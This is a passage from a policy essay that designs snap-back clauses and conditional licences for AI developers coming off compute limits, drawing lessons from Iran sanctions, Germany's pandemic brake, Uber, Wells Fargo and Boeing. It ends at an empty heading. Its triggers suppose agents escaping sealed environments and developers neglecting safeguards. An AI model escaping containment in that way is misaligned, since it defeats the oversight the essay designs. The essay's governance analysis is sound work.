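Iran also accused the Europeans of bad faith. It cited the Cairo arrangement and said American pressure had stopped France from honouring a last-minute understanding. The Europeans replied that Iran "did not engage seriously" with their offer.

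Another argument is that countries that break an agreement can't use the rights it gives them. Iran, Russia and China say that the Europeans complied with American sanctions and failed to deliver the trade Iran had been promised. France denies violating the deal. Sedehi notes that the International Court of Justice has repeatedly refused to dismiss cases at an early stage on this ground, though it has left open whether the argument could succeed later in a case.

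No court has settled the dispute. If the notification was invalid, the resolution expired on 18 October 2025 and the old sanctions ended permanently. Sada El-Balad's *إيران* reports that Iran's UN envoy told the Council this on 27 October 2026.

### What happened after the sanctions returned

The clause brought the sanctions on Iran back on schedule despite opposition from two permanent members of the Security Council, and most of the Council treats them as binding. Whether countries obeyed the clause and whether it changed Iran's conduct are separate questions.

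Countries have applied the restored UN sanctions on Iran unevenly. The EU restored its own sanctions on 29 September 2025, and Turkey froze the assets of people and organisations on the restored lists. JURIST reports that Russia and China said they would keep trading with Iran, particularly in energy and defence. The UN measures don't ban buying Iranian oil, so energy trade isn't necessarily a breach, but arms sales are. It is hard to know how many other countries comply, because the UN bodies that should collect this information aren't working.

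One of these bodies is a committee with the same members as the Council. It needs consensus for its decisions, even to adopt an agenda, so a single member can block it. In September 2026 it still had no chair, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). A panel of experts was supposed to investigate violations, but Russia and China rejected all eight candidates UN officials proposed. On 17 September they vetoed a renewal of the panel's mandate. Massoud (2026), in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, reports that the United States now wants a new body to do the monitoring. The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) describes one possibility, a monitoring team run by a group of Western countries, like the one that followed when UN monitoring of North Korea ended.

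The vote on the panel was 11 to two, with two abstentions. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* records that in March 2026 the Council had voted by the same margin to hold a debate on Iran, despite Russian and Chinese objections. Permanent members can't veto procedural decisions, so that debate went ahead. The same majority couldn't appoint anyone to monitor the sanctions, because the negotiators of 2015 had protected the sanctions' return from a veto but not their enforcement.

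Iran's conduct did not improve after the sanctions returned. It said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement, but it stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 27 October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Council that Iran was allowing inspectors to work only at the Bushehr power plant, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). The agency still couldn't verify Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* reports that in September the agency's board had referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, for the first time in 20 years.

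The snap-back is not to blame for all of this. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, after the June bombing and before the European notification, and another war began in February 2026. The threat of sanctions may have achieved more than the sanctions themselves, since Iran agreed to the Cairo arrangement 12 days into the 30-day countdown. But for years the threat had not stopped Iran from exceeding the deal's limits. American sanctions had already taken away much of what Iran gained from the deal, so it had less to lose. The Europeans may also have hesitated because the clause did not let them bring back only some of the measures.

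### Germany's emergency brake

During the pandemic, Germany tried a snap-back triggered by a published number, so nobody had to make a complaint. On 3 March 2021, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of the 16 states agreed to reopen in five steps, with an "emergency brake". If an area's seven-day total stayed above 100 new infections per 100,000 residents for three days in a row, the rules in force until 7 March would return on the second working day afterwards.

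Each state had to write the brake into its own regulations because the agreement was not a law. Brandenburg at first set the threshold at 200. North Rhine-Westphalia let districts above 100 keep shops open for customers with a negative test, and Berlin relied on more testing instead of reimposing all the closures. Merkel publicly criticised several states at the end of March.

Parliament then made the brake a federal law, which took effect in late April. If a district stayed above 100 for three days, a night-time curfew and limits on private meetings applied two days later without a decision by the state. Above 165, schools had to stop teaching in person. The restrictions ended only after five consecutive working days below the threshold, so they were easier to bring back than to lift. The law expired on 30 June.

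The federal law largely solved the problem of uneven application, since states could be stricter but not more lenient. Its effect on infections is much less clear. The national rate peaked at about 170 within days of the law taking effect, too soon for the law to have caused the turn. In May 2021 the COVID-19 Data Analysis Group at LMU Munich found no direct link between the brake and the reproduction number. People may have become more careful while parliament debated the law, and vaccination and warmer weather probably helped too. An expert committee that evaluated Germany's pandemic measures for the government in 2022 complained that poor data and overlapping measures made it hard to isolate any single measure's effect.

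Germany's experience is therefore better evidence that an automatic rule gets a restriction applied than that the restriction works. Whether AI restrictions work depends mainly on whether they limit the right activity.

### The choices a drafter has to make

The table compares the two clauses and suggests a version for the example ladder. The suggestions are illustrative, and the reasons for them follow.

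| Choice | Resolution 2231 | German federal law | Example ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may trigger the return | Any country in the deal | Nobody, because the infection rate decides | The regulator, the lead auditor, or a recorded breach of the compute limit |
| Default if nobody acts | Sanctions return after 30 days | Restrictions apply after two days | The lower limit applies within 24 hours |
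| Standard of proof | The complaining country's belief | A rate above 100 for three days | A confirmed event on a published list |
| Appeal | Up to 35 days of talks beforehand | In court afterwards | To an independent panel afterwards |
| How far restrictions return | All six resolutions | All measures set for that rate | One step, or to the halt after a serious incident |
| Work already under way | Limited protection for contracts | No general exemption | Runs pause and auditors secure the weights |
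| Expiry | 18 October 2025 | 30 June 2021 | After five years, unless the restriction has returned |

### Who may trigger it, and on what proof

More than one person should be able to start a snap-back, because a single official may come under pressure to do nothing. On the example ladder, the regulator and the lead embedded auditor could each start one by confirming a listed event. If the developer's records showed a breach of the compute limit, the snap-back would start automatically.

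Rival developers should be able to send evidence to the auditor but not to trigger the return of restrictions, since they would benefit from a competitor's halt. The American attempt in 2020 also shows why the clause should define what happens when a developer leaves. If several developers adopted the ladder by agreement and one withdrew, the one that withdrew should lose any power to bring restrictions back for the others.

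The standard of proof is harder to set. If a 5% chance of danger justifies moving a developer down, as in the earlier example, requiring the regulator to prove that the step is more likely than not to be dangerous would set the bar ten times too high. But requiring only a 5% chance would lead to frequent disputes, because nobody can estimate a risk that precisely.

The drafter can avoid both problems by requiring strong proof that a listed event happened but no separate proof that it was dangerous. Suppose the list includes an agent reaching the live internet from a sealed environment. The auditor would have to confirm this from the logs, but the developer couldn't keep its limit by arguing that the agent did no harm, because the drafter has already decided that the event is serious enough to bring the restrictions back. In Resolution 2231, by contrast, "significant non-performance" left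 room to argue about both what Iran had done and how much it mattered.

A fixed list, by contrast, can go out of date, like California's infection thresholds, so the regulator should be able to revise it before each step begins. The regulator shouldn't be able to change it during a step to spare a developer that has just met a trigger, or to catch one that hasn't.

### Acting first and hearing the appeal later

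Thirty days' notice made sense for Iran because it left time for diplomacy, but an AI developer could use that time to finish the run that had caused the concern. At the 15% step, 30 days of capability research uses as much compute as all the developer's chips provide in four and a half days. If the developer could also insist on a 35-day dispute procedure first, the total would rise to nearly ten days.

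The lower limit should therefore apply before the appeal, with just enough delay to stop the work safely. A panel independent of both the regulator and the developer could then have 14 days to decide whether the listed event happened. If it missed the deadline, the restriction would stay, because otherwise a developer could win by slowing the panel down. A regulator that wanted to keep the restriction might also cause delays, so the developer should be able to go to court as soon as the 14 days had passed.

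A drafter who wants talks before a snap-back should state whether skipping them makes the snap-back invalid. The Europeans and their opponents are still arguing about this. For the example ladder, the safest rule is that the regulator and the developer may talk at any time, but talks never delay the return of restrictions.

A developer that wins its appeal should get credit for the probation time it has already served. Suppose an auditor's mistake halts a developer seven weeks into a nine-week probation period, and the panel takes two weeks to correct it. With credit for the seven weeks, the developer becomes eligible for its next step four weeks after the mistake. If it had to start the period again, it would wait 11 weeks.

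The default should also cover the people who enforce the restriction. Auditors should keep their posts until their successors start, their funding shouldn't depend on a new vote, and the developer shouldn't be able to veto their appointment. Otherwise a restriction could return in law with nobody to check compliance, as the UN sanctions did.

### How far down, and what happens to work in progress

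If every trigger brought back a complete halt, a regulator might hesitate to confirm any but the worst events. Going down one step is easier to justify. Moving from 15% to 5% cuts capability research by two-thirds but lets the developer keep its published safety research and most of its revenue.

Moving a developer back one step may not be enough if the same failure could also happen at the lower step. If a sealed environment has a security flaw, agents can escape at the 5% step too, though perhaps a third as often. After a confirmed serious incident, the clause should return the developer to the halt until auditors have tested the repair. Moving back one step is probably enough after a breach of the compute limit or too many near misses.

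The drop from no limit to the 30% step needs particular care. A developer with no limit might be using 80% of its compute for capability research. The drop would free half of its chips in a day, and it might not have enough customers to use them. The clause should require the developer to leave chips idle if it has no other use for them, because exempting those chips would cancel much of the restriction.

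Training runs in progress are the closest equivalent to the contracts in the Iran deal. Letting them finish would avoid wasting time and money, but it would reward a developer for starting as many runs as possible when it expected a trigger. A 60-day run that began the day before a trigger could continue for another 59 days.

A pause wastes little training because developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and other data that allow a run to continue from the same point. The clause could require each run to stop at its next checkpoint and give the auditors control of the files. A developer that won its appeal would lose time but keep the training already done. Suppose a developer on the 30% step had runs using 12%, 8% and 4% of its compute and dropped to 15%. After the pause, it could resume either the largest run or the other two, if the auditors were satisfied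 that the chosen runs had not caused the problem.

The clause needs a separate rule for models that finished training before the trigger. For capability research, the developer could go back to an older model and stop using any it had completed since its restrictions were last eased, though its researchers would still know what they had learned from the newer model. The developer could keep serving customers with the newer model unless the trigger concerned how it behaved towards them.

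The developer shouldn't be fined for having trained the model within the limit. Resolution 2231 similarly rules out punishing past business that was lawful. That protection is worth copying because it reassures developers and investors without giving them a right to continue.

### When the clause expires

An expiry date can make a snap-back clause unreliable just when people need it. The resolution was due to end in October 2025, so the Europeans had to choose between using the clause and losing it. If they had notified the Council on 1 October, the resolution would have ended before the 30 days were up.

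Suppose the example ladder came with a clause lasting one year from the start of the 5% step. Three nine-week probation periods would take 27 weeks, so the clause would cover only the first 25 weeks after the limit was removed. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about 2.7-fold in those 25 weeks. The clause would therefore expire when the developer was using models much more capable than any it had tested on the ladder.

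A longer-lasting snap-back clause would help, and so would a rule that starting a snap-back stops the countdown to the clause's expiry. A restriction that has already returned should also stay in force after the clause expires, as in Resolution 2231. An indefinite clause would be safer still, but a legislature may be unwilling to give a regulator a permanent power to halt research. Five years with a review after four would be a reasonable compromise, though AI is progressing so quickly that nobody can know whether the list of triggers would still make sense by then.

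### Whether an automatic rule is fair

The due-process objection is that a developer could lose months of research without a hearing, perhaps because of a mistake. A rule written in advance also can't account for every circumstance. If a saboteur staged an incident to stop a rival's research, the restriction would return just as it would after a real failure.

Courts have sometimes allowed governments to act before a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop a mine immediately if it created an imminent danger, because the owner could get a prompt hearing afterwards. Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the federal emergency brake in November 2021. It accepted that parliament could impose the restrictions directly by law, and counted their limited duration in their favour. A court might be less sympathetic to an AI regulator,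 since the danger from a model is harder to see than that from a collapsing mine. This is another reason to tie the clause to definite events and offer a quick appeal.

Leaving each case to an official's judgment can also be unfair, because it invites favouritism. Even without favouritism, officials face strong pressure to avoid unpopular decisions, as the German states did in March 2021. An automatic rule makes it easier for officials to act and harder for developers to lobby them.

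Discretion is more useful for ending a restriction early. The Security Council could have cancelled the return of sanctions at any time, but only by passing a new resolution. An AI regulator could have a similar power, provided it published its reasons and the auditors' advice. If a saboteur had staged the incident, the regulator could lift the restriction as soon as the auditors had traced the cause, unless the saboteur had exposed a weakness that the developer's own models could also exploit.

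## Attaching conditions to a restored permission

A snap-back clause lets a developer carry on until something goes wrong. Under a conditional licence, permission ends on a set date unless the regulator renews it, so the developer has to keep showing that it is fit to hold the licence. The difference matters most when no new information about the developer is coming in. Suppose the auditors at a developer on the 15% step resign and nobody replaces them. Their absence isn't a trigger, so under a snap-back clause alone the developer could stay at 15% indefinitely. Under a conditional licence, it will have no audit to submit when its permission runs out, and it will drop back to 5%.

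A regulator can combine a time-limited licence with a snap-back clause. If an agent escapes in the second week of a licence that lasts several months, waiting for the licence to expire would be too slow, so the snap-back clause is needed to restore the restrictions sooner.

Regulators in other industries have often put conditions on a company after a serious failure. Transport for London, which licenses the city's minicabs, kept Uber on short licences. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, stopped the bank Wells Fargo from growing. The Federal Aviation Administration limited how many 737 MAX aircraft Boeing could build.

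| | Uber in London | Wells Fargo | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Short licences to operate | No growth in total assets | 38 aircraft a month |
| What the firm had to show | That it was a "fit and proper" operator | Better oversight and risk management | That it had fixed its quality-control problems |
| Who checked | TfL, consultants and a court | Outside experts and the Federal Reserve | FAA inspectors |
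| How long it took | Short licences since 2017 | Seven years and four months | About 21 months to the first increase |
| Result of a failure | Another refusal, but no interruption of service | The cap stayed, and the Federal Reserve could add restrictions | No increase in production |

According to their regulators, all three companies improved, but without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the improvement the conditions caused.

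### Uber's short licences in London

Uber received a five-year licence in 2012. In September 2017 Transport for London (TfL) refused to renew it, partly because Uber had misled TfL about how it took bookings and had software that could help it evade regulators. Uber appealed. *The Queen on the Application of UCG v Westminster Magistrates' Court* (Burnett and Supperstone, 2019) records that Uber came to accept that the refusal was justified but argued that it had since changed. In June 2018 the chief magistrate agreed and granted a licence for 15 months instead of five years, so that TfL could test the new arrangements.

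A group of taxi drivers challenged Uber's licence in the High Court, arguing that the magistrate had granted a probationary licence in the hope that Uber would become fit to hold it. The judges, Burnett and Supperstone, found that she had applied the full test of fitness. All sides agreed that she could shorten the licence and attach conditions, but had no power to grant a provisional licence on an easier test.

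This rule would be awkward for staged relaxation, because no developer can show at the 5% step that it is fit to work without a limit. A law that restores permission in steps should therefore set a separate test for each step.

When the 15 months ran out, TfL still could not resolve two questions about Uber, and it granted two more months. The chair of the London Assembly's transport committee, Florence Eshalomi, called this a "non-decision" in the London Assembly's *Uber Licence extension* (2019). She asked what TfL would learn in two months that it had not learned in 15.

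At the end of the two months, TfL refused Uber a licence again. Its *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019) explains that a change to Uber's systems had let unauthorised drivers put their photos on other drivers' accounts. Passengers got into cars with people who appeared to be the drivers they had booked. The court that heard Uber's next appeal put the total at 24 drivers and 14,788 trips.

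Uber kept operating after the refusal because, under the *Private Hire Vehicles (London) Act 1998*, a decision that would make an existing business unlawful takes effect only once the time for an appeal has passed or the appeal is over. A regulator can make a suspension or revocation immediate for reasons of public safety, but the wording of that exception does not include a refusal to renew. On this wording, TfL could have stopped Uber sooner by revoking its licence than by letting it run out.

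Uber kept operating for ten months and used the time to improve. In September 2020, Westminster Magistrates' Court granted it an 18-month licence in *Uber London Limited v Transport for London*. Uber's breaches of the rules had fallen from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to four in the second quarter of 2020, though London spent much of that quarter in lockdown, which presumably reduced the number of trips. The judge also gave weight to the board's interventions and to the executives' insight into what had gone wrong. Gouriet and Holland, who represented a taxi drivers' association in the case, are more critical. In *Uber and the fit and proper person test*, they stress that Uber had committed many breaches during its earlier 15-month licence.

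The refusal seems to have worked as a threat. Uber fixed its systems quickly afterward, and passengers kept their service. An AI developer that could continue during an appeal would be a bigger problem, because task length grows almost sixfold in ten months at the four-month doubling time used earlier. A lapse should therefore take effect before the appeal, as a snap-back does.

### The asset cap on Wells Fargo

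Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts and credit cards without customers' knowledge. The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (February 2018) barred the bank from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. Compliance was easy to check because the bank already reported its assets every quarter.

The bank had 60 days to submit plans to improve its board's oversight and its risk management. The cap would stay until the Federal Reserve had accepted the plans, the bank had carried them out, and an outside review had satisfied the Federal Reserve. After the changes had become part of the bank's ordinary business, a second outside review would check whether they were effective and would last.

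The first review was due by 30 September 2018, and the Federal Reserve lifted the cap six years and eight months later with its *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order* (2025). The Federal Reserve (2025) announced that it had examined the outside assessments and completed its own. The other conditions stayed in force until March 2026, when the Federal Reserve (2026) ended them after the second review.

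The cap is a useful model in some ways. It let the bank keep serving its customers while giving it a strong reason to improve, and the remaining conditions let the regulator see whether the improvements lasted once the bank could grow again. But the Federal Reserve lifted the cap all at once, without first allowing a few per cent of growth to test the new controls.

Its timetable would also be far too slow for AI, because the cap lasted longer than the five years suggested earlier for the whole snap-back clause in the example ladder.

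### The production cap on the Boeing 737 MAX

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Later that month the FAA (2024) told Boeing that it would not let the company expand production until it was satisfied that the quality-control problems had been resolved. The limit was 38 aircraft a month. *FAA Halts Production Expansion of Boeing 737 MAX* (Clarke, 2024) reports that a six-week audit then found multiple instances in which Boeing and a supplier had allegedly broken quality-control requirements.

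In October 2025 the FAA raised the limit to 42, after safety inspectors conducted what Yamat and Funk (2025) describe as extensive reviews of the manufacturing lines. This 11% increase is much smaller than the step from 5% to 15% on the example ladder, which is a tripling.

For much of this time the cap of 38 aircraft a month had little effect. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* (2025) notes that output in 2024 fell well below that level because of investigations and a strike that idled factories for almost eight weeks. A good record at 25 aircraft a month wouldn't show that a factory could safely build 38.

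The same problem could arise on the example ladder if a developer at the 15% step used only 6% of its compute for capability research. It would need 15 clean weeks to provide as much evidence as six clean weeks at the full 15%. A regulator should therefore count probation time in proportion to how much of the allowed compute the developer uses. Otherwise, a developer could advance to the next step after doing very little research on the current one.

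The FAA used a more informative method to restore another permission, which let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates. Every new aircraft needs one to confirm that it is safe to operate. The FAA had withdrawn this permission for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). In July 2026 it extended the permission to all aircraft of both types, citing eight months of data that showed consistent quality (FAA, 2026).

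When a regulator and a company review work in alternating weeks, the regulator can compare the company's judgments with its own under similar conditions. An AI regulator could have its auditors review a random half of a developer's research jobs before they run, while the developer's staff review the rest. If the auditors found a safety problem in 6% of jobs and the developer in only 2%, the developer would probably be missing about two-thirds of the problems.

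### The evidence from criminal probation

None of the three cases shows whether it is better to punish every small breach or to save a severe penalty for the worst breaches. The best-known experiments on this question involve people on criminal probation.

People on ordinary probation in Hawaii could miss appointments and fail drug tests many times before a judge sent them to prison, sometimes for years. In 2004 Steven Alm, a judge in Honolulu, started a programme called HOPE, in which everyone received a clear warning and had to take frequent, random drug tests. Anyone who broke a rule went before the judge within days and usually spent a few days in jail.

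Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman published a randomised trial of the programme in 2009. They assigned about two-thirds of 493 people to HOPE and the rest to ordinary probation. After a year, police had arrested 21% of the HOPE group for new crimes, compared with 47% of the others. In the HOPE group, 13% of drug tests were positive, compared with 46% in the other group.

A larger trial did not reproduce the benefit. In 2016, Pamela Lattimore and colleagues reported on 1,504 people at sites in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. About 40% of those in HOPE and 44% of those on ordinary probation were arrested again, a difference that was not statistically significant. The programme did reduce drug-related arrests at one site. The researchers judged that the sites had followed the HOPE model well, so poor implementation does not seem to be the main explanation.

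Ordinary probation may also have been stricter already at the four sites, which would leave less room for improvement. The Hawaiian trial enrolled people who seemed likely to break the rules, and it relied on a judge who had designed the programme and believed in it. Some of the original effect may have been luck or something particular to Honolulu. The larger trial covered four places, so I would give it more weight when predicting results somewhere new.

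Even if HOPE had worked everywhere, we would learn little from it about AI companies. A drug test shows fairly clearly whether someone broke the rule, and the person who broke it is the one who goes to jail. In a company, a research team may break a rule while shareholders bear the cost. Companies also have lawyers and can weigh a small penalty against the profit from a breach. People who can't resist a drug may respond mainly to what will happen tomorrow, but a board can plan years ahead. There are also too few AI developers to run a trial that could show whether small penalties work on them.

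### Small penalties for small breaches

Even without HOPE, there is an argument for making penalties more certain. Suppose a developer saves $10 million by cutting its monitoring. If officials impose a $200 million fine in only 2% of such cases, the expected cost is $4 million, which is less than the developer saves. A $20 million fine imposed in 80% of cases has an expected cost of $16 million, which is more than the developer saves, so it is the better deterrent despite being a tenth of the size.

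Officials seem to hesitate when their only penalty is severe. Refusing Uber a licence would have affected 45,000 drivers and about three million customers, and TfL first tried a two-month extension. But small fines can fail to deter breaches. If the breach in the example were worth $50 million to the developer, it would pay the $20 million fine and carry on.

Time is probably a better currency than money, because a delay costs more when research is more valuable. The conditions on the example ladder could work like this for breaches such as late reports or gaps in monitoring:

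- The first breach on a step adds a week to the probation period.
- The second stops new training runs until the auditors have tested the remedy.
- The third moves the developer down a step.

Anything on the list of snap-back triggers would skip this sequence, and so would hiding an incident.

### Conduct or outcomes

A condition can concern what a company does or what happens as a result. Most conditions on Uber's 2018 licence were about conduct. According to TfL's *Uber London Limited licensing decision* (2019), the company had to produce an independently verified report every six months, add three non-executive directors to its board, and give at least 28 days' notice of changes to its operating model. It also had to maintain arrangements for reporting possible crimes to the police.

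These conditions are easy to check, but a company can meet them and still fail. The photo fraud happened while Uber was subject to them. A change to an app isn't necessarily a change to an operating model, so the requirement to give 28 days' notice may not have applied.

Conditions on outcomes come closer to what the regulator cares about than conditions on conduct do, but they are slow to test when the outcome is rare, and they give the company a reason not to look for bad news. An AI licence could use both kinds, with outcomes such as escapes and excess compute use serving as triggers and conduct conditions helping the regulator detect them. The most important conduct conditions would be a minimum level of monitoring, access for embedded auditors, and notice before the company uses a significantly more capable model in the research. The notice requirement should also cover any change that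 could weaken a safeguard, whatever the company calls it.

Uber's case also suggests that a developer should have to report a suspected failure before it knows the cause, and keep reporting until somebody else has confirmed the repair. Uber told TfL in November 2018 that it had dismissed a driver whose profile carried someone else's photo, but did not mention fraud on the form. It believed a software fix had solved the problem. More cases appeared, and it took four audits to find all 24 people. The judge put this down to "misplaced optimism rather than an attempt to mislead".

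### Renewal or lapse

Letting a permission lapse by default makes the developer, which has most of the evidence, responsible for proving safety. It also lets a regulator restrict a developer by doing nothing. The regulator could miss its deadline because it is understaffed, or deliberately because it is hostile.

Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a federal licence for a continuing activity does not expire while the agency considers a renewal application that the holder filed on time. Congress would have to override this rule to make an AI licence lapse during that period. Otherwise a developer could file its application the day before a decision was due and keep working until the agency decided.

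If a permission ends before the regulator has decided whether to extend it, the outcome should depend on who caused the delay. On the example ladder, each permission could last 18 weeks, twice the nine-week probation period. A developer that had not submitted complete evidence in time would drop a step when the permission ended. If the evidence was complete but the regulator had not decided, the permission would continue for four weeks, during which the developer could not start large training runs or bring more capable models into the research. After those four weeks, the independent panel that hears snap-back appeals would decide.

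The extra four weeks resemble Uber's two-month extension, except that the developer would have a reason to want the decision soon, whereas Uber had to accept some new conditions but could otherwise carry on as before. The regulator should also have to list the unanswered questions when the extension begins, so that the decision is not made without evidence.

### Who pays the monitor

The three regulators relied on different people. Boeing's output limit depended on government inspectors. Wells Fargo commissioned outside reviews, but the Federal Reserve had to approve the experts and the scope of their work. Uber and its regulator each hired consultants.

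TfL commissioned the technology firm Cognizant, which found that Uber managed software changes less well than a company in its position should. Uber made improvements and hired KPMG to check them. TfL then had PA Consulting review KPMG's work, and PA agreed that Uber had closed the main gaps. The agreement is reassuring, although KPMG may have been more careful because it knew the regulator was interested. TfL was more critical of Uber's own assurance reports, because it found inaccurate data in them and thought Uber had failed to recognise the importance of some breaches.

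A randomised trial with companies provides better evidence on this choice. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, and published the results in 2013. The plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.

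Under the normal system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so we can't say how much the payment contributed to these results. Smoke measurements are also much easier to repeat than assessments of an AI model's aims. The trial is still more relevant to AI developers than HOPE, because it tested how companies respond.

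Developers should pay for the monitoring through a levy. The levy needs to be a fixed amount, or a developer could complain about the cost each time the auditors wanted to look more closely. The regulator should choose and instruct the auditors, and pay a second team to repeat part of their work without warning.

### What ends probation

Wells Fargo had the clearest route out of its restrictions. The Federal Reserve lifted the bank's asset cap after one outside review, then lifted the rest of the order about nine months later, after a second outside review. In the example ladder, removing the compute limit would similarly be the last step, but conditions would still apply afterward.

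Uber's probation has become longer. It received a 30-month licence in March 2022, according to IT Pro's *Uber secures 30-month licence to operate in London*. TaxiPoint's *Uber secures new TfL London operator's licence until March 2027* (2024) reports another of the same length. Longer licences reward a good record and save the regulator work. They would be risky for AI, because the length of tasks AI can complete would grow 2.8-fold during a six-month licence but about 180-fold during a 30-month one. A regulator could keep the licences at six months and reward a good record with lighter audits instead.

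The special conditions could end after four consecutive clean renewals without a compute limit. The developer would also need to have brought at least two significantly more capable models into its research during that time, because a good record with one model is weak evidence about the next. A developer with a perfect record would finish in about two and a half years, including 27 weeks on the lower steps.

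### The risk of permanent control

Developers could reasonably object that conditions like these never end. A regulator risks blame if it releases a company that then causes a disaster, but usually risks much less by waiting. American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* describes how the cap's open-ended terms made the bank's growth uncertain. The bank's chief executive had played down those terms when the order imposing the cap came out, and the cap lasted seven years.

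The order set deadlines for the bank's plans and first review, but none for the Federal Reserve's decision. Much of what examiners find at a bank is confidential, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the bank was improving slowly or the regulator was being too cautious. The FAA's cap on Boeing also had no end date, unlike the three-year deferred prosecution agreement the company signed in 2021. By contrast, the Commerce Department's restriction on two Anthropic models lasted only weeks.

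Reviews on set dates, with written reasons, would limit the problem. At each renewal, the regulator would have to state which condition the developer had failed to meet, what evidence it relied on, and what would meet the condition next time. It could add a condition only in response to new evidence, and the developer could challenge the decision before the panel. If the reasons contained secrets, the panel could see the full version and the public could see a summary.

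Uber's history suggests that this helps but doesn't guarantee release. Each expiry date forced TfL to make a decision, and Uber twice persuaded a court that it had become fit to operate. But seven years after the first refusal, TfL was still granting it only half the maximum term. The example ladder would also need a final date. The five-year limit on its snap-back clause could apply to the conditions too, unless a restriction had returned by then.

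A developer would still have to follow whatever rules applied to the whole industry. Banks and airlines are permanently supervised, and few people think this is unfair, because their competitors are too. Special conditions on one developer are harder to justify once it has shown it is no more dangerous than its rivals. If the regulator thinks all of them are too dangerous, it should tighten the general rules instead of keeping one company on probation.

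## Whether restrictions can still be brought back once a firm has regained momentum

Licence conditions and snap-back clauses work only if a developer expects someone to enforce them. It has good reason to expect this when a regulator first eases a restriction, because it has little to lose and stopping it again would disrupt little. Two years later, the same developer may have several new models, thousands of businesses that rely on them, new investors and allies in the legislature. This momentum makes the restriction harder to bring back.

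A threat that was sensible to make can later no longer be worth carrying out, and a developer that foresees this has less reason to comply. Suppose a developer could save $100 million by neglecting its safeguards, with a 50% chance of triggering the snap-back clause, and would lose $1 billion if the restriction returned. If it is sure the regulator would act, its expected loss from neglect is $500 million, so it keeps the safeguards. If it thinks the regulator would act only one time in ten, its expected loss under the same clause is $50 million, and neglect is cheaper.

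### Time inconsistency

Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce is no longer the best one when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of houses on a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built there, and if people believed it would never pay for dams and levees, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them, so they build and the government pays for the dams and levees.

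The officials in this example aren't short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott argue that policymakers can weigh the whole future correctly at every point and still do worse than if a rule had bound them. In their two-period version, people act in the first period partly on what they expect the government to do in the second. When the second period comes, the government chooses the best policy given what people have already done, and ignores how their expectations of that policy affected their actions. This is harmless only if people's early actions don't depend on the later policy, or if changing those actions wouldn't have affected anyone's welfare.

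Neither exception is likely to apply to AI. A developer will probably work more carefully at the 5% step if it expects the regulator to enforce the snap-back, and that care matters for safety.

Kydland and Prescott's other example, patents, is more encouraging because it shows that governments can keep some promises that become inconvenient. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but few people would seriously propose abolishing the inventor's patent, because patents encourage the next invention. It probably helps that thousands of future inventors would notice a broken promise. An AI regulator may deal with only five developers, so it may have less reason to keep its word.

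A snap-back clause is meant to replace discretion with a rule. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can require the same action in all circumstances, such as never paying flood relief, or set different responses in advance for different circumstances. A snap-back clause is the second kind. But the people who wrote a rule can usually rewrite it, so a firm may still doubt that the restrictions would return.

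### What a snap-back can and can't undo

Bringing back a restriction reverses some of a developer's gains and leaves others in place:

| What the developer gained | What happens after a snap-back |
|---|---|
| Research jobs in progress | They stop at the next checkpoint |
| Compute for capability research | It goes back to customers or sits idle |
| Access to a model on the developer's servers | The developer can close it |
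| Successor models already trained | Auditors can lock them away, but they still exist |
| Researchers' know-how | It stays with them |
| Published methods | Anyone can keep using them, including rivals |
| Copied or stolen weights | They remain out of reach |

Iran's nuclear programme is a useful parallel. Under the 2015 deal, Iran sent most of its enriched uranium abroad and put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage, but its engineers still knew how to build and run them. Iran later moved on to more advanced machines, and the return of UN sanctions in 2025 couldn't remove what the engineers had learned from running them. However, Iran gained much of this later experience by breaking the deal, whereas a developer that moves up a step gains its experience with the regulator's permission.

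Reimposing an earlier limit doesn't restore a developer's earlier rate of progress, because the developer keeps its know-how. If its researchers have learned to get twice as much from each chip, the regulator would have to halve the old limit to restore the original pace.

Unused compute creates a different problem. The AI Futures Project describes the chips that a restriction keeps away from capability research as "dry tinder", because they could make progress very fast once the restriction ends. If a developer's total compute doubles while it climbs the example ladder, lifting the limit could give it 40 times as much compute for capability research as it had at the start of the 5% step. Compared with the 30% step, the increase would still be more than threefold, and it could happen in a day. The developer could then regain momentum much faster than a regulator working in nine-week periods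 could respond.

The project considers this a bigger danger for international agreements, which might last for years or decades, than for domestic rules, which it expects to provide at most about a year of extra time. Its international plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction", a mechanism it regards as less important domestically. Extra steps at 50% and 70% would be a less drastic precaution.

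### How long the threat lasts in a simple model

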